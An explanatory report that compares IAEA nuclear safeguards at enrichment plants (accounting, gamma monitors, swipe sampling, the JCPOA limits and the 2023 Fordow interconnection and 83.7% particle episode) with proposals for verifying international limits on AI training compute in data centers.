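# Telling weapons-relevant from civilian activity in nuclear facilities and AI data centers

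## The inspector's problem in nuclear plants and AI data centers

Some industrial facilities can do civilian and weapons-relevant work with the same equipment. A uranium enrichment plant can produce material for power station fuel or for the core of a bomb. A reactor that generates electricity also makes plutonium. A data center of artificial intelligence (AI) chips can be used to answer customers' questions or to build a new, more capable model. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna inspects nuclear facilities and made its first field inspection in 1962. Its accounting, inspections and measurements are called safeguards. AI data centers have no such inspectorate, but researchers have begun to work out what one would need to do, drawing heavily on the history of arms control.

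### How civilian plants come to hold bomb material

About 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction most readily, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. The share of uranium-235 is called the enrichment level. Most power reactors need fuel enriched to 3 to 5%, and a weapon needs about 90%.

The two isotopes are chemically almost identical, so a plant has to separate them by weight. It turns the uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and feeds the gas into centrifuges, tall cylinders that spin very fast. The heavier molecules drift toward the wall, and gas slightly richer in uranium-235 collects nearer the axis. A single centrifuge enriches the gas very little, so operators pipe many into a cascade, in which each stage passes its richer gas to the next.

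Enrichment works the same way whatever the product is for. A cascade fed with natural uranium produces reactor fuel. The same machines produce something closer to bomb material if the operator feeds the fuel-grade gas back in or changes the piping so that the gas goes through more stages. Enriching uranium to fuel grade takes most of the separative work, the measure of enrichment effort, that a bomb requires. In its glossary, the IAEA (2022) defines uranium below 20% enrichment as low enriched, and this material would need further enrichment before anyone could use it in a weapon. Uranium at 20% or above is highly enriched, and the agency classes it as "direct use" material.

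Plutonium takes a different route. Even fuel enriched to 4% is still about 96% uranium-238, and when a uranium-238 nucleus absorbs a neutron and then emits two beta particles, it becomes plutonium-239. Nobody has to arrange this. It happens in every uranium-fueled power reactor, for as long as the reactor runs. The plutonium comes out inside the spent fuel, mixed with intensely radioactive fission products, and a state that wanted it for weapons would have to separate it chemically, a step known as reprocessing. (How long the fuel stayed in the reactor affects which plutonium isotopes it holds, and so how attractive they are to a bomb maker.)

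The inspector looks for different violations at enrichment plants and reactors. A commercial enrichment plant has no need to make 90% enriched uranium, so finding any there would be damning. Plutonium in a reactor's spent fuel is not suspicious in itself, so the inspector checks whether anyone has removed it or used the reactor to make more than the operator reported. The IAEA gives the example of an operator who puts undeclared uranium targets into a safeguarded reactor, irradiates them and then removes them.

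### What the IAEA has to detect, and how soon

The legal basis for nuclear inspections is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970. Every party without nuclear weapons promises not to acquire them and accepts a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all nuclear material in all peaceful activities on its territory or under its control. In return, the treaty protects its right to civilian nuclear energy, including enrichment. The five recognized nuclear-weapon states (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) don't have to accept comprehensive safeguards. They offer the agency a list of civilian facilities, and the agency chooses which of them to inspect. This matters for the comparison with AI because proposals for AI verification usually focus on the United States and China, and neither has ever been subject to comprehensive safeguards.

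Inspectors cannot track every gram of nuclear material, so the agency bases its inspection effort on the "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount from which it cannot rule out that someone could make one bomb. This is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of contained uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. For uranium enriched to less than 20%, it is 75 kg of uranium-235, the amount in 1.5 tonnes of uranium enriched to 5%. These are planning figures that allow for losses in manufacture, not critical masses, and a skilled designer might be able to make a bomb with less.

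The agency also has to decide how quickly it should notice a loss. It starts from the conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn the material into finished metal parts for a weapon. The estimate is deliberately pessimistic because it assumes the state has already built every workshop it needs, tested the processes and made all the non-nuclear components. The timeliness goals in the 2001 edition of the IAEA's glossary roughly follow these conversion times.

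| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, not irradiated | 8 kg plutonium or 25 kg uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from oxides and other compounds | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | Same | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low enriched, natural or depleted uranium | 75 kg uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

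The inspection goals match conversion times only loosely. On the IAEA's assumptions, a state that diverted plutonium metal the day after a monthly inspection could finish bomb parts in ten days, well before the next one. Conversion time excludes transport and final assembly, so a complete weapon would take a little longer, but the goals still do not guarantee that inspectors will arrive in time. They make early detection likely enough to be a risk for the state, which is how the IAEA describes deterrence, though it concedes that it cannot offer absolute assurance. It may also relax the goals for a state in which it has found no sign of hidden nuclear work.

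### Declared sites and undeclared ones

That last condition raises a separate problem. Checking whether a declared site is doing what its operator declared takes very different methods from finding out whether the country has undeclared sites. At a declared enrichment plant, the agency knows the layout, has records of the nuclear material and can install cameras. To find an undeclared plant, it first has to look for clues that the plant exists.

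The safeguards objectives follow this division. Under a comprehensive agreement, the IAEA tries to detect diversion of declared material, undeclared production or processing at declared facilities, and undeclared material or activities anywhere in the state. For its first decades, it concentrated on declared facilities. Comprehensive agreements always covered undeclared material in law, but routine inspections gave access only to agreed points within declared sites. The discovery in the early 1990s of undeclared nuclear work in states with such agreements, above all Iraq, exposed this weakness.

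The response was the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement whose model text dates from 1997. A state that adopts it reports on much more of its nuclear industry, from uranium mines to exports of specialized equipment, and lets inspectors visit places outside the usual inspection points. Inspectors normally give 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are already inspecting the same site.

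Even with these powers, the second question is much harder to answer. For 2024, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 of the 137 states it considered that had both agreements in force, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. For another 61, it could draw that conclusion only about declared material because it was still evaluating possible undeclared activities. It reached the same narrower conclusion for 31 states without the protocol.

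Writers on AI verification make the same distinction. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) separate checking that declared uses of computing comply with the rules from checking that no undeclared uses exist. For the second task, a verifier, the outside party that does the checking, must account for all the work done in known data centers and rule out hidden ones. To detect hidden data centers, Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose tracking chips from the factory onward rather than relying on spotting secret buildings. They argue that few companies can make advanced chips, so the supply chain is narrow enough to monitor.

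Telling civilian from weapons-relevant activity is mostly a problem at declared sites, where inspectors have access but lawful and unlawful work look alike. A clean result at a declared site is reassuring only to the extent that inspectors can be confident no secret site exists. A state with a secret centrifuge cascade or data center could do its unlawful work there and follow every rule at its declared facility.

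### Chips, clusters, training and inference

An AI chip is a processor built to do very large numbers of multiplications and additions at once. A cluster is a group of such chips, often many thousands, joined by a network fast enough for them to work on a single job. The chips work on a model, which consists mainly of a long list of numbers, called weights, that determine the model's output for any given input.

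Training is the computation that sets those numbers. A language model predicts the next word at each position in a batch of text, and the chips calculate how wrong the predictions were. The chips then work backward through the model to find how each weight contributed to the error, and adjust every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. This cycle repeats over an enormous quantity of text. Inference is the use of the finished model, such as when a chatbot answers a customer's question, and it leaves the weights unchanged.

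The usual unit for the size of either job is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Suppose that 10,000 chips each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. The total is then

10⁴ × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

An inspector cannot tell from this sum what the chips were doing. The same cluster could have performed the same number of operations over the same 90 days while serving customers. In this respect, a FLOP total is more like an enrichment plant's electricity bill than the enrichment level of its product.

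Why would a state want to limit or watch training and leave inference alone? One reason is that training is where a new capability comes into existence, and once the weights exist their owner can copy them cheaply and run them anywhere. Another is economic. Inference is what customers pay for, and a rule that left it alone would cost the industry less and would give inspectors less reason to look at anyone's private queries. Size is also something a rule can state. Scher and Thiergart take a ceiling on the computation in a training run as their example because it sometimes serves as a proxy for risk, though they admit that an ideal agreement would restrict dangerous development directly. (The particular thresholds that lawmakers have chosen are a separate matter.)

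A state might also want warning of a rival's AI development more than limits on it. An article in War on the Rocks, a defense and foreign policy outlet, describes a hypothetical agreement in which the United States and China would each declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation. Both would continue developing AI, but neither would be caught by surprise. According to the article, the agreement would fail if a small lead in AI could become lasting dominance, because the leading country would then have no reason to warn its rival, and monitoring technology would not change that.

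Regulating training but not inference is also a policy choice, and it could become outdated. Scher and Thiergart warn that future agreements may have to cover inference or post-training (the further training that follows the main run). The rules that Baker and colleagues want to make verifiable also extend to deployment. Before releasing a model widely, a state might have to show that the model had passed tests for whether it helps people build weapons of mass destruction.

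### What any such check needs

Inspectors of both nuclear plants and AI data centers need an agreed definition of the forbidden activity and a signal that tracks it, and they must detect the activity before it is complete.

Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, diversion means removing material from peaceful activities to make a nuclear explosive "or for purposes unknown". Material that the state cannot explain is therefore enough, and inspectors do not have to prove that anybody was building a bomb. A rule on AI could similarly treat unexplained chip time as the violation. Scher and Thiergart move in this direction when they suggest that a data center might show that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. But AI has no equivalent of the significant quantity. The 8 kg figure rests on the fixed physics of plutonium, whereas better algorithms keep lowering the computation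 that a given capability requires. Baker and colleagues explicitly set this problem aside. Even if a verifier established that a model took fewer than some number of operations to train, it would still need a separate argument that the number was related to the danger.

The 1963 test-ban talks show how a poor signal can make agreement harder. Seismographs could not always tell an underground nuclear test from an earthquake, so verification also required on-site inspections. According to War on the Rocks, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year while the United States asked for seven. There were other disagreements too, and the treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests. Enriched uranium gives a far better signal because the enrichment level is a physical property of the gas that instruments can measure. Uranium removed from a facility also stays missing, so an inspector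 can still find the shortfall months later. But a chip used for a forbidden training run looks like any other chip afterward, so the verifier has to rely on records made at the time or watch the work as it happens.

Better signals usually reveal more than the verifier needs to know. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, political scientists whose work War on the Rocks draws on, argue that arms control is rare because the access that reassures one side can expose the other's weaknesses. This problem is worst when permitted and prohibited work happen in the same building. One AI cluster may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programs, and a monitor that learns enough to rule out a prohibited run may also learn how quickly the country can mobilize its computing power.

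Nuclear inspectors also have some time to act after a significant quantity of material is diverted, because it must still be made into metal and then a weapon. The IAEA's timetable tries to fit inspections into that interval. Baker and colleagues take large-scale use of AI computing to mean thousands of chips over several months, but those months are the training run itself, and little comparable work remains between a finished run and a usable model. Developers also save copies of the weights during training. An inspector who stops a four-month run in its final week has probably prevented very little, since the last saved copy is already most of what the operator wanted.

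## How an enrichment plant reveals what it is producing

The enrichment level is a good signal, but inspectors have to know where in the plant to measure it. The right place depends on how the operator has connected the centrifuges.

### Stages and cascades

A stage is a group of centrifuges working side by side on gas of the same enrichment level. Each stage splits its gas into a slightly richer stream, which goes forward to the next stage, and a poorer one, which goes back to the previous stage. Adding centrifuges to a stage lets it handle more gas, while adding stages lets the cascade reach a higher enrichment level. Fresh uranium enters partway along the cascade. The product leaves at one end, and the leftover uranium, known as tails, leaves at the other.

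The number of stages depends on the technology. The Georges Besse plant in France, which forced the gas through porous membranes, used about 1,400 stages to make reactor fuel (Laughter 2009, *Profile of World Uranium Enrichment Programs*). A centrifuge separates the isotopes far more in one pass, so a centrifuge cascade needs many fewer stages. Commercial operators add capacity by running more cascades in parallel. Header pipes collect the gas from all the machines in a cascade, so an inspector can learn a good deal from a few pipes without going near the centrifuges.

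### How much work a bomb takes

The calculation of separative work starts with a value function, which gives a number to each kilogram of uranium according to its enrichment level:

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

Here x is the fraction of uranium-235, so 5% is 0.05, and ln is the natural logarithm. V is zero when the two isotopes are evenly mixed and rises as the uranium approaches either pure isotope. The separative work in a job is the value of what comes out minus the value of what went in:

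SWU = P V(xp) + W V(xw) − F V(xf)

P, W and F are the masses of product, tails and feed, in kilograms of uranium, and xp, xw and xf are their enrichment levels. The result is also in kilograms, and one kilogram of separative work is one separative work unit, or SWU. According to MIT notes on the subject, the formula is useful because separative work in an ideal cascade is proportional to the total flow of material through the machines, and so to the energy and capital needed.

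Take 27.8 kg of uranium at 90%, which contains 25 kg of uranium-235, the IAEA's significant quantity. The feed is natural uranium at 0.711% and the tails are at 0.3%. No uranium disappears in the process, so the feed must be

F = 27.8 × (0.90 − 0.003) / (0.00711 − 0.003) ≈ 6,067 kg,

which leaves about 6,040 kg of tails. The value function comes to 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the tails and 4.869 for the feed. With unrounded figures, the total is about 5,364 SWU.

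If the operator stops partway, stores the uranium and finishes later, the work in the two steps adds up exactly to the original total. This assumes, for simplicity, that the tails from the second step are at the natural level, so they can be reused as ordinary feed.

| Enrichment level of the stock | Uranium needed to make 27.8 kg at 90% | Work already done | Work remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.711% (natural) | 6,067 kg | 0 | 5,364 SWU |
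| 5% | 579 kg | 4,166 SWU (78%) | 1,198 SWU |
| 20% | 129 kg | 4,931 SWU (92%) | 433 SWU |
| 60% | 42 kg | 5,250 SWU (98%) | 114 SWU |

Enriching uranium to 5% takes more than three-quarters of the work needed to reach 90%, because enrichment is mostly the removal of uranium-238. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235. At 5% there are 19, at 20% there are four, and at 90% there is one for every nine atoms of uranium-235. The early steps process far more gas, so they take most of the work.

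Inspectors therefore have to keep track of what a country has in storage as well as what its cascades are making today. A stock at 60% needs about a fiftieth of the work that natural uranium does, and the same machines could finish the job correspondingly sooner. (The table assumes no losses and a particular level of tails. The IAEA's planning figure for uranium at 5% is a good deal higher, at 1.5 tonnes.)

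### Checking the pipes and weighing the cylinders

The IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Enrichment Plants*, a 2019 guide for designers and operators, lists three things to look for at an enrichment plant: missing declared uranium, extra fuel-grade uranium made from undeclared feed, and uranium enriched above the declared maximum. The third is the most serious if the product is highly enriched. No single instrument covers all three.

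A state must give the agency detailed plans for an enrichment plant at least 180 days before construction starts, and as-built plans at least 180 days before the first nuclear material arrives (Laughter, McCowan and colleagues, 2012, *Implementing Safeguards-by-Design at Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants*). Inspectors compare the building with the plans and return to check it throughout the plant's life. They visually trace the pipes between the cascades and the stations where workers connect cylinders, looking for valves, branches and connections that the plans do not show.

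Checking a plant's pipes against its plans has no percentage error, because an inspector either sees an extra pipe or misses it. Pipes that run through closed spaces are easy to miss, and a plant that can switch quickly between products has more connections to examine. The IAEA suggests fitting access panels with sensors that alert the agency when someone opens them, and cameras can record changes between visits. Even a plant that matches its plans exactly could be processing undeclared uranium through declared pipes.

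Inspectors also learn from the plans how much separative work the plant can do. At some plants, the agency calculates the work implied by the declared feed, product and tails and compares it with this capacity. A large gap could mean that some centrifuges were doing undeclared work, or that they were idle, since most plants do not run at full capacity all the time. The comparison is also too coarse to catch a small violation. Laughter reports that Capenhurst, a commercial plant in England, had a capacity of 5 million SWU a year at the end of 2008, which is more than 900 times the work in the example above.

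Weighing gives more reliable figures for the accounts. Uranium hexafluoride is solid at room temperature and travels in steel cylinders. Inspectors choose cylinders at random and weigh them, usually on the operator's scale because it is the most accurate available. They first test the scale with certified weights, which the agency can keep at the plant under seal. After weighing a cylinder, they may seal it so that on the next visit they can concentrate on cylinders without an intact seal.

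The agency wants every shipment and receipt to be available for checking, and it checks at least 20% of the flow. If each cylinder has a one-in-five chance of being picked, inspectors will probably miss a single falsified cylinder, but they have about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of picking at least one of ten falsified cylinders.

Random selection works only if the operator must commit to its figures first. Under a "mailbox" system, the operator records each cylinder soon after filling or disconnecting it, in a log it cannot later change. It then leaves the cylinder in an agreed place for an agreed time, during which inspectors may arrive and compare the cylinder with the record.

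Once a year, inspectors check the whole inventory and calculate the material unaccounted for, or MUF. They take the opening stock, add receipts, subtract shipments and compare the result with the stock present, for both total uranium and uranium-235. The two figures never match exactly, because scales and samples have errors and some uranium settles inside pipes and equipment. The IAEA tests statistically whether ordinary measurement error could explain the gap, and it looks at the trend over several years. Random errors should push the MUF up in some years and down in others, whereas a faulty instrument or a steady diversion would keep pushing it the same way.

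This method works less well at large plants. With tails at 0.3%, a plant using 5 million SWU a year could produce about 690 tonnes of uranium at 5%, containing roughly 35 tonnes of uranium-235. A 0.2% error in measuring that uranium-235 is about 70 kg, close to the 75 kg significant quantity for low enriched uranium. Annual accounting could therefore show a gap of that size even if no one had diverted any material. Scales also cannot distinguish fuel-grade uranium from tails, so inspectors need to measure enrichment separately.

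### Measuring uranium-235 with gamma rays

Uranium-235 emits gamma rays of a characteristic energy, and a detector placed against a cylinder can count them. Uranium absorbs these rays strongly, so nearly all the ones that reach the detector come from a thin layer just inside the wall. Because the detector always measures about the same thickness of uranium, the count rises in proportion to the enrichment level. Inspectors calibrate the detector on material of known enrichment and correct for the steel wall.

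A measurement can take minutes, and its random error shrinks as the detector counts more gamma rays. Ten thousand counts give a random error of about 1%, and halving that error takes four times as long. Longer counting does not correct errors caused by poor calibration, a wrong estimate of the wall thickness, or a different enrichment level deeper in the cylinder. For a more accurate answer, inspectors take a sample and send it to a laboratory, which is slower and more intrusive. The agency usually combines a few laboratory analyses with many quick gamma measurements.

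The same technique works on header pipes. Inspectors can measure the gas inside with a portable detector, the Cascade Header Enrichment Monitor (CHEM). The IAEA used one at Portsmouth, Ohio, to help confirm that the United States was diluting surplus highly enriched uranium to low enriched uranium. *IAEA Verification Experiment at the Portsmouth Gaseous Diffusion Plant* reports that the detector measured one pipe carrying highly enriched gas and a narrower one carrying the low enriched product.

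A portable detector covers only the time of the visit. The agency therefore also developed monitors that stay on the pipe. Its On-Line Enrichment Monitor (OLEM) had gone into service at centrifuge plants by 2016, according to Lebrun, Moeslinger and colleagues (2016), in *Enrichment Measurement with the On-Line Enrichment Monitor (OLEM)*. *Modeling and Analysis Methods for an On-line Enrichment Monitor* (2016) explains the method. A gamma detector measures the uranium-235 in the pipe, while pressure and temperature sensors show how dense the gas is and therefore how much uranium there is in total. In simplified form,

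enrichment level = K × R × T / p,

where R is the gamma count rate from the gas, T is its absolute temperature, p is its pressure and K is a calibration constant for that pipe and detector.

Any error in these readings causes an error in the measured enrichment. If the pressure sensor reads 2% low, gas enriched to 5% will appear to be at 5.1%. Uranium stuck to the inside of the pipe also adds gamma rays that do not come from the gas. These errors matter for precise accounting, but they are small compared with the change from 5% to 20%, which would quadruple the signal at the same pressure and temperature. *A Robust Infrastructure Design for Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plant Unattended Online Enrichment Monitoring* accordingly presents early detection of highly enriched uranium as the monitor's main safeguards purpose. The monitor could also help check the uranium-235 balance if paired with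 devices that weigh the cylinders during feeding and filling.

Inspectors must also be able to trust the sensors. *Monte Carlo Uncertainty Quantification for an Unattended Enrichment Monitor* describes a monitor that could take its pressure reading from either the operator's gauge or a separate sensor belonging to the inspectors. Using the operator's gauge saves equipment, but inspectors then need a way to confirm that the signal is genuine. A monitor also measures only the pipe it is attached to, so inspectors must have traced the others. Not every plant has a monitor. Capenhurst had removed its older continuous monitor and was still waiting for a replacement when the IAEA published its guide in 2019.

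### What particles show about past enrichment

Gamma detectors measure the uranium in front of them, while swipe samples can show what a plant made before inspectors arrived. An inspector wipes a cloth over surfaces in the plant, seals it in a bag and sends it to a laboratory. The IAEA has used swipe samples since 1996 to look inside cascade halls for enrichment above the declared level.

The method works because plants leak small amounts of gas, for instance when workers disconnect a cylinder or open a pipe. The gas reacts with moisture in the air and forms tiny solid particles, each with the same mix of isotopes as the gas. Uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years, so the mix barely changes while the particle lies on the floor.

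Laboratories can analyze all the uranium on the cloth together or measure individual particles. If a sample holds 999 particles enriched to 4% and one of the same size enriched to 60%, the average is 4.06%, which looks unremarkable. Measuring the particles one by one would reveal the one at 60%. Even a particle a thousandth of a millimeter across contains roughly six billion uranium atoms, enough for a mass spectrometer (an instrument that sorts atoms by mass) to measure the isotopes well. The larger uncertainty is whether the cloth picked up a particle from the most highly enriched gas. If it did not, the sample will understate the highest enrichment the plant reached.

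Swipe samples usually take weeks or longer to transport and analyze. Inspectors also cannot tell from one particle whether the plant made a few grams or many kilograms, when it did so, or whether the particle arrived on used equipment from somewhere else. When inspectors found particles enriched to 83.7% at Iran's Fordow plant in 2023, they could not tell from the particles alone whether the operator had meant to reach that level.

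Swipes are also useful outside declared plants. The IAEA (2025) reported that its inspectors had found particles of processed uranium at three undeclared locations in Iran during visits in 2019 and 2020. It decided against visiting a fourth because extensive clearing and leveling there had left nothing worth checking.

### The Hexapartite agreement on access

Several of these methods require inspectors to enter the cascade hall, and for years plant owners resisted letting them in. Centrifuge designs are commercial secrets, and another country could use them to build its own enrichment plant, so there were both commercial and nonproliferation arguments for keeping inspectors away from the machines.

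Walker (2017) reports in *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* that disagreements, particularly over access, delayed a standard safeguards approach for more than a decade. In November 1980, six countries with centrifuge technology began negotiating with the IAEA and Euratom, the European nuclear authority. The six were the United States, the United Kingdom, West Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and Australia. The British, West Germans and Dutch ran a joint enrichment program but struggled to agree on a position. By late 1981, Walker found, the British and West German governments feared that the Dutch would settle terms for the plant at Almelo on their own.

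After two and a half years of talks, the negotiators settled on "limited-frequency unannounced access", which Menzel describes in *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants*. Inspectors could ask to enter the cascade hall without warning a small number of times, and the operator had to let them in within two hours. According to Laughter, the negotiators considered two hours long enough for the operator to protect proprietary information but too short to remove all evidence of illicit activity.

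The arrangement worked because inspectors needed to see pipes and connections, while the valuable secrets were mostly in the centrifuges. Operators could lay out a fixed route that showed the piping but hid the centrifuges. Current IAEA guidance also allows curtains or covers, but only where restricting access is not enough. The two-hour rule would not work on its own for AI data centers, because an operator can stop a computing job in seconds. Inspectors who arrived two hours later would need a trustworthy record of what the chips had been doing.

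The negotiators also limited what the instruments would reveal. They chose a "go/no-go" gamma test for the cascade hall, which shows only whether the product gas is below 20%, as *Gamma techniques for IAEA (International Atomic Energy Agency) safeguards at centrifuge enrichment cascades* explains. An inspector does not learn the exact enrichment level or much about how the plant runs. But gas just below 20% passes, even though producing it takes about 92% of the work needed for the bomb in the example.

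The project's members made that choice because they considered production of highly enriched uranium a greater danger than diversion of low enriched uranium. Plants have since grown, and Laughter reported in 2009 that the approach had become labor-intensive and would be expensive to apply at the largest ones. The IAEA also acknowledges that some plants could produce a significant quantity faster than it previously thought, so inspectors who visit the cascade hall a few times a year might arrive too late. Continuous monitors can cover the time between visits, but inspectors still need to enter the hall to confirm that the readings are genuine and that no new pipe bypasses the monitors.

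## Detecting changes to the centrifuge cascades at Natanz and Fordow

Until June 2025, Iran enriched uranium at Natanz, which has a main plant and a smaller pilot plant, and at Fordow, which is deep inside a mountain. The IAEA used most of the methods described above at these sites, and in 2023 its inspectors twice noticed unannounced changes at Fordow within days. They have since lost access to both sites.

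### What the 2015 nuclear deal allowed

In 2015, Iran agreed to limit its nuclear program in return for relief from sanctions. The other parties to the deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), were China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. The technical limits are in *Annex I*, which the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, has published. Iran began to exceed them in 2019, a year after the United States left the deal. The table compares the limits with the position in February 2023, as the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2023) reported it. (The IR-1 is Iran's oldest centrifuge, and the IR-2m, IR-4 and IR-6 are more advanced.)

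| | JCPOA limit | Duration | Position in February 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment level | 3.67% | 15 years | Up to 60% |
| Enriched uranium stock | 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride (202.8 kg of uranium) | 15 years | About 3,761 kg of uranium |
| Natanz main plant | 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges in 30 cascades | 10 years | 50 cascades running, 14 of them with advanced centrifuges |
| Fordow | No enrichment and no nuclear material | 15 years | 1,044 IR-1 centrifuges enriching to 20% and 332 IR-6 centrifuges enriching to 60% |

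The permitted stock contained about 7.4 kg of uranium-235, less than a third of the 25 kg in a significant quantity. Even if Iran had enriched all of it without losses, it would not have had enough for one bomb by the IAEA's measure.

The negotiators limited piping as well as centrifuges. At Fordow, Iran had to remove the pipes that could connect certain cascades. At the Natanz pilot plant, it had to weld the pipework of its test cascades so that the enriched and depleted gas mixed again and could not be collected separately. It also agreed to fill the pipes of another cascade with epoxy resin. Inspectors could confirm these measures by looking, and Iran could not have reversed them without conspicuous work. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a research group in Washington, Iran removed more than 13,000 centrifuges under the deal, about two-thirds of its total.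 Iran stored them at Natanz under continuous monitoring.

Iran also accepted much closer inspection than its safeguards agreement required. The IAEA could use enrichment monitors and electronic seals that reported their status to inspectors on site, and ask for daily access to Natanz and Fordow. Iran agreed to apply the Additional Protocol and to give early notice of new facilities. For 20 years, inspectors could count and number rotor tubes and bellows, the main spinning parts of a centrifuge. For 25 years, they could follow Iran's uranium ore concentrate to the plant that converts it into other compounds. These last two measures were mainly useful against secret plants, because an undeclared cascade would need a source of both centrifuges and uranium.

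If the agency suspected undeclared work elsewhere in the country, Iran could propose other ways to settle the question, but the process was limited to 24 days. Iran and the agency had 14 days to agree, a commission of the deal's parties then had up to seven days to advise on a solution, and Iran had three more to carry it out.

### How a cascade changes, and what gives it away

The centrifuges in a cascade can do a limited amount of separative work each day. To enrich uranium to a higher level, an operator has to accept less product, add centrifuges or start with more enriched feed.

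An operator may be able to change the feed without new piping, by connecting a different cylinder. It can also join two cascades so that one further enriches the other's product (the IAEA calls these interconnected cascades), or change the connections within a cascade so that the gas passes through more stages. Iran had fitted one IR-6 cascade at Fordow with modified sub-headers, the smaller pipes that link the centrifuges to the main pipes, and the IAEA noted that these made the cascade easier to rearrange.

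Each change leaves different evidence. Inspectors can find a new connection by tracing the pipes, but they need to check the cylinders to notice a change of feed. Gamma measurements or particles in a swipe sample may show that the product has reached a higher enrichment level.

The plant's accounts also have to balance. According to the IAEA's quarterly report of 31 May 2023, Iran estimated that over three months it had fed 775.0 kg of uranium hexafluoride enriched up to 5% into the Fordow cascades. It estimated that it had taken out 22.9 kg enriched up to 60%, 53.6 kg up to 20% and 697.9 kg of tails up to 2%, and that 0.7 kg had stayed in the equipment. The outputs and residue total 775.1 kg, which is within 0.1 kg of the feed.

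The uranium-235 should balance too. Taking each enrichment level at its stated maximum, the feed contained about 26.2 kg of uranium-235 and the three outputs contained about 26.0 kg. If Iran had secretly enriched the 22.9 kg to 83.7% instead, that product would have held about 3.7 kg more uranium-235. If the extra had all come from the tails, they would have been at about 1.2%, not 2%, and inspectors could have measured the difference in the tails cylinders.

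This check depends on accurate figures, and the figures here were Iran's own estimates. At the Natanz pilot plant, Iran estimated it had made 16.6 kg of uranium enriched to 60% in the same period, but the agency measured 17.8 kg, about 7% more. After February 2021, inspectors could verify the main Natanz plant's product only after workers removed it from the cascades, so they had to rely on estimates for the gas still inside.

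### The undeclared change at Fordow in January 2023

In November 2022, Iran told the IAEA that it would connect Fordow's two IR-6 cascades, each with 166 centrifuges, and use them to enrich uranium from 5% to 60%. Inspectors confirmed the new arrangement on 22 November. Three days later, the agency told Iran that it would inspect the plant more often and more intensively.

On 21 January 2023, inspectors making an unannounced visit found the cascades connected in a substantially different way. The feed and the declared product were the same, but the 60% product now came from the cascade with the modified sub-headers instead of the other one. Iran then said it had made the switch on 16 January, after another unannounced inspection that day. Whatever Iran intended, switching after an inspection meant it could run the new configuration unseen by inspectors until their next visit.

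The IAEA's *Cascade Interconnection Change at Fordow* (2023) treated Iran's failure to declare the change in advance as a breach of Article 45 of its safeguards agreement. The undeclared connection was a breach whatever the plant was producing, so inspectors did not need to show that Iran had made weapons-grade uranium. Iran provided revised design information on 25 January and again a month later, and kept the new arrangement.

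The agency had detected the change within five days. Fordow produced about 19 kg of uranium hexafluoride enriched to 60% between late November and mid-February, or roughly 0.23 kg a day. At that rate, five days' output would have contained less than 1 kg of uranium, compared with the 42 kg at 60% needed for one significant quantity in the earlier worked example. So the inspectors had ample warning of what these two cascades were doing, although Iran already had a larger stock elsewhere.

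When inspectors returned after the five-day delay, they could still detect the change because the rearranged pipes were in place and the uranium was in a cylinder. A forbidden computing job could have started and finished in that time.

### The particles enriched to 83.7%

On 22 January, the day after they found the new connection, inspectors took swipe samples at the point where Fordow's operators sample the product. The laboratory found particles enriched to as much as 83.7%. The agency told Iran that this did not match the declared enrichment level and asked for an explanation.

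Iran replied on 20 February that "unintended fluctuations in enrichment levels may have occurred during transition period". It suggested they happened when it began producing uranium enriched to 60% in November or when workers replaced a feed cylinder. Flow through a cascade is unsteady at such times, so the explanation was physically possible. TimesLIVE (2023) reported that enrichment can spike by accident, but that this spike was relatively large.

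Inspectors next sampled the product cylinder, which had been collecting Fordow's 60% uranium since November. Laboratory analysis found that the contents were enriched to no more than 60%. This was good evidence that Iran had not added a large quantity of more highly enriched uranium to the cylinder, but a small quantity could have escaped notice. Mixing 0.1 kg of gas at 83.7% with 19.1 kg at 60% gives an average of 60.1%. The sample also could not show whether anyone had drawn off gas somewhere else.

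The IAEA therefore asked Iran for more information. At meetings between 22 February and 19 March, Iran provided operating data, which inspectors compared with their own measurements. On 30 March, the IAEA wrote that the information was "not inconsistent" with Iran's explanation and that it had no further questions at that stage. It had found no sign that Iran had collected uranium enriched above 60% at Fordow. But it could not rule out diversion there until after the annual check of the plant's inventory, and it was still evaluating the results at the end of May.

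"Not inconsistent" is weaker than saying that Iran had proved its account. Laurence Norman of the Wall Street Journal, cited by the London-based Persian-language broadcaster Iran International, argued that the agency had little choice but to accept explanations that seemed plausible, though it could reopen a case if new information emerged. In a statement published by the UK government, Britain, France and Germany called the particles "grossly inconsistent" with the declared level and described the episode as part of a wider escalation.

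The agency also could not look up when the spike had occurred or how long it had lasted, because no instrument had been measuring Fordow's product continuously. In June 2023, Director General Rafael Grossi told the IAEA's board that the agency had installed enrichment monitors at Fordow and the Natanz pilot plant for the first time, to detect such variations sooner (IAEA, 2023).

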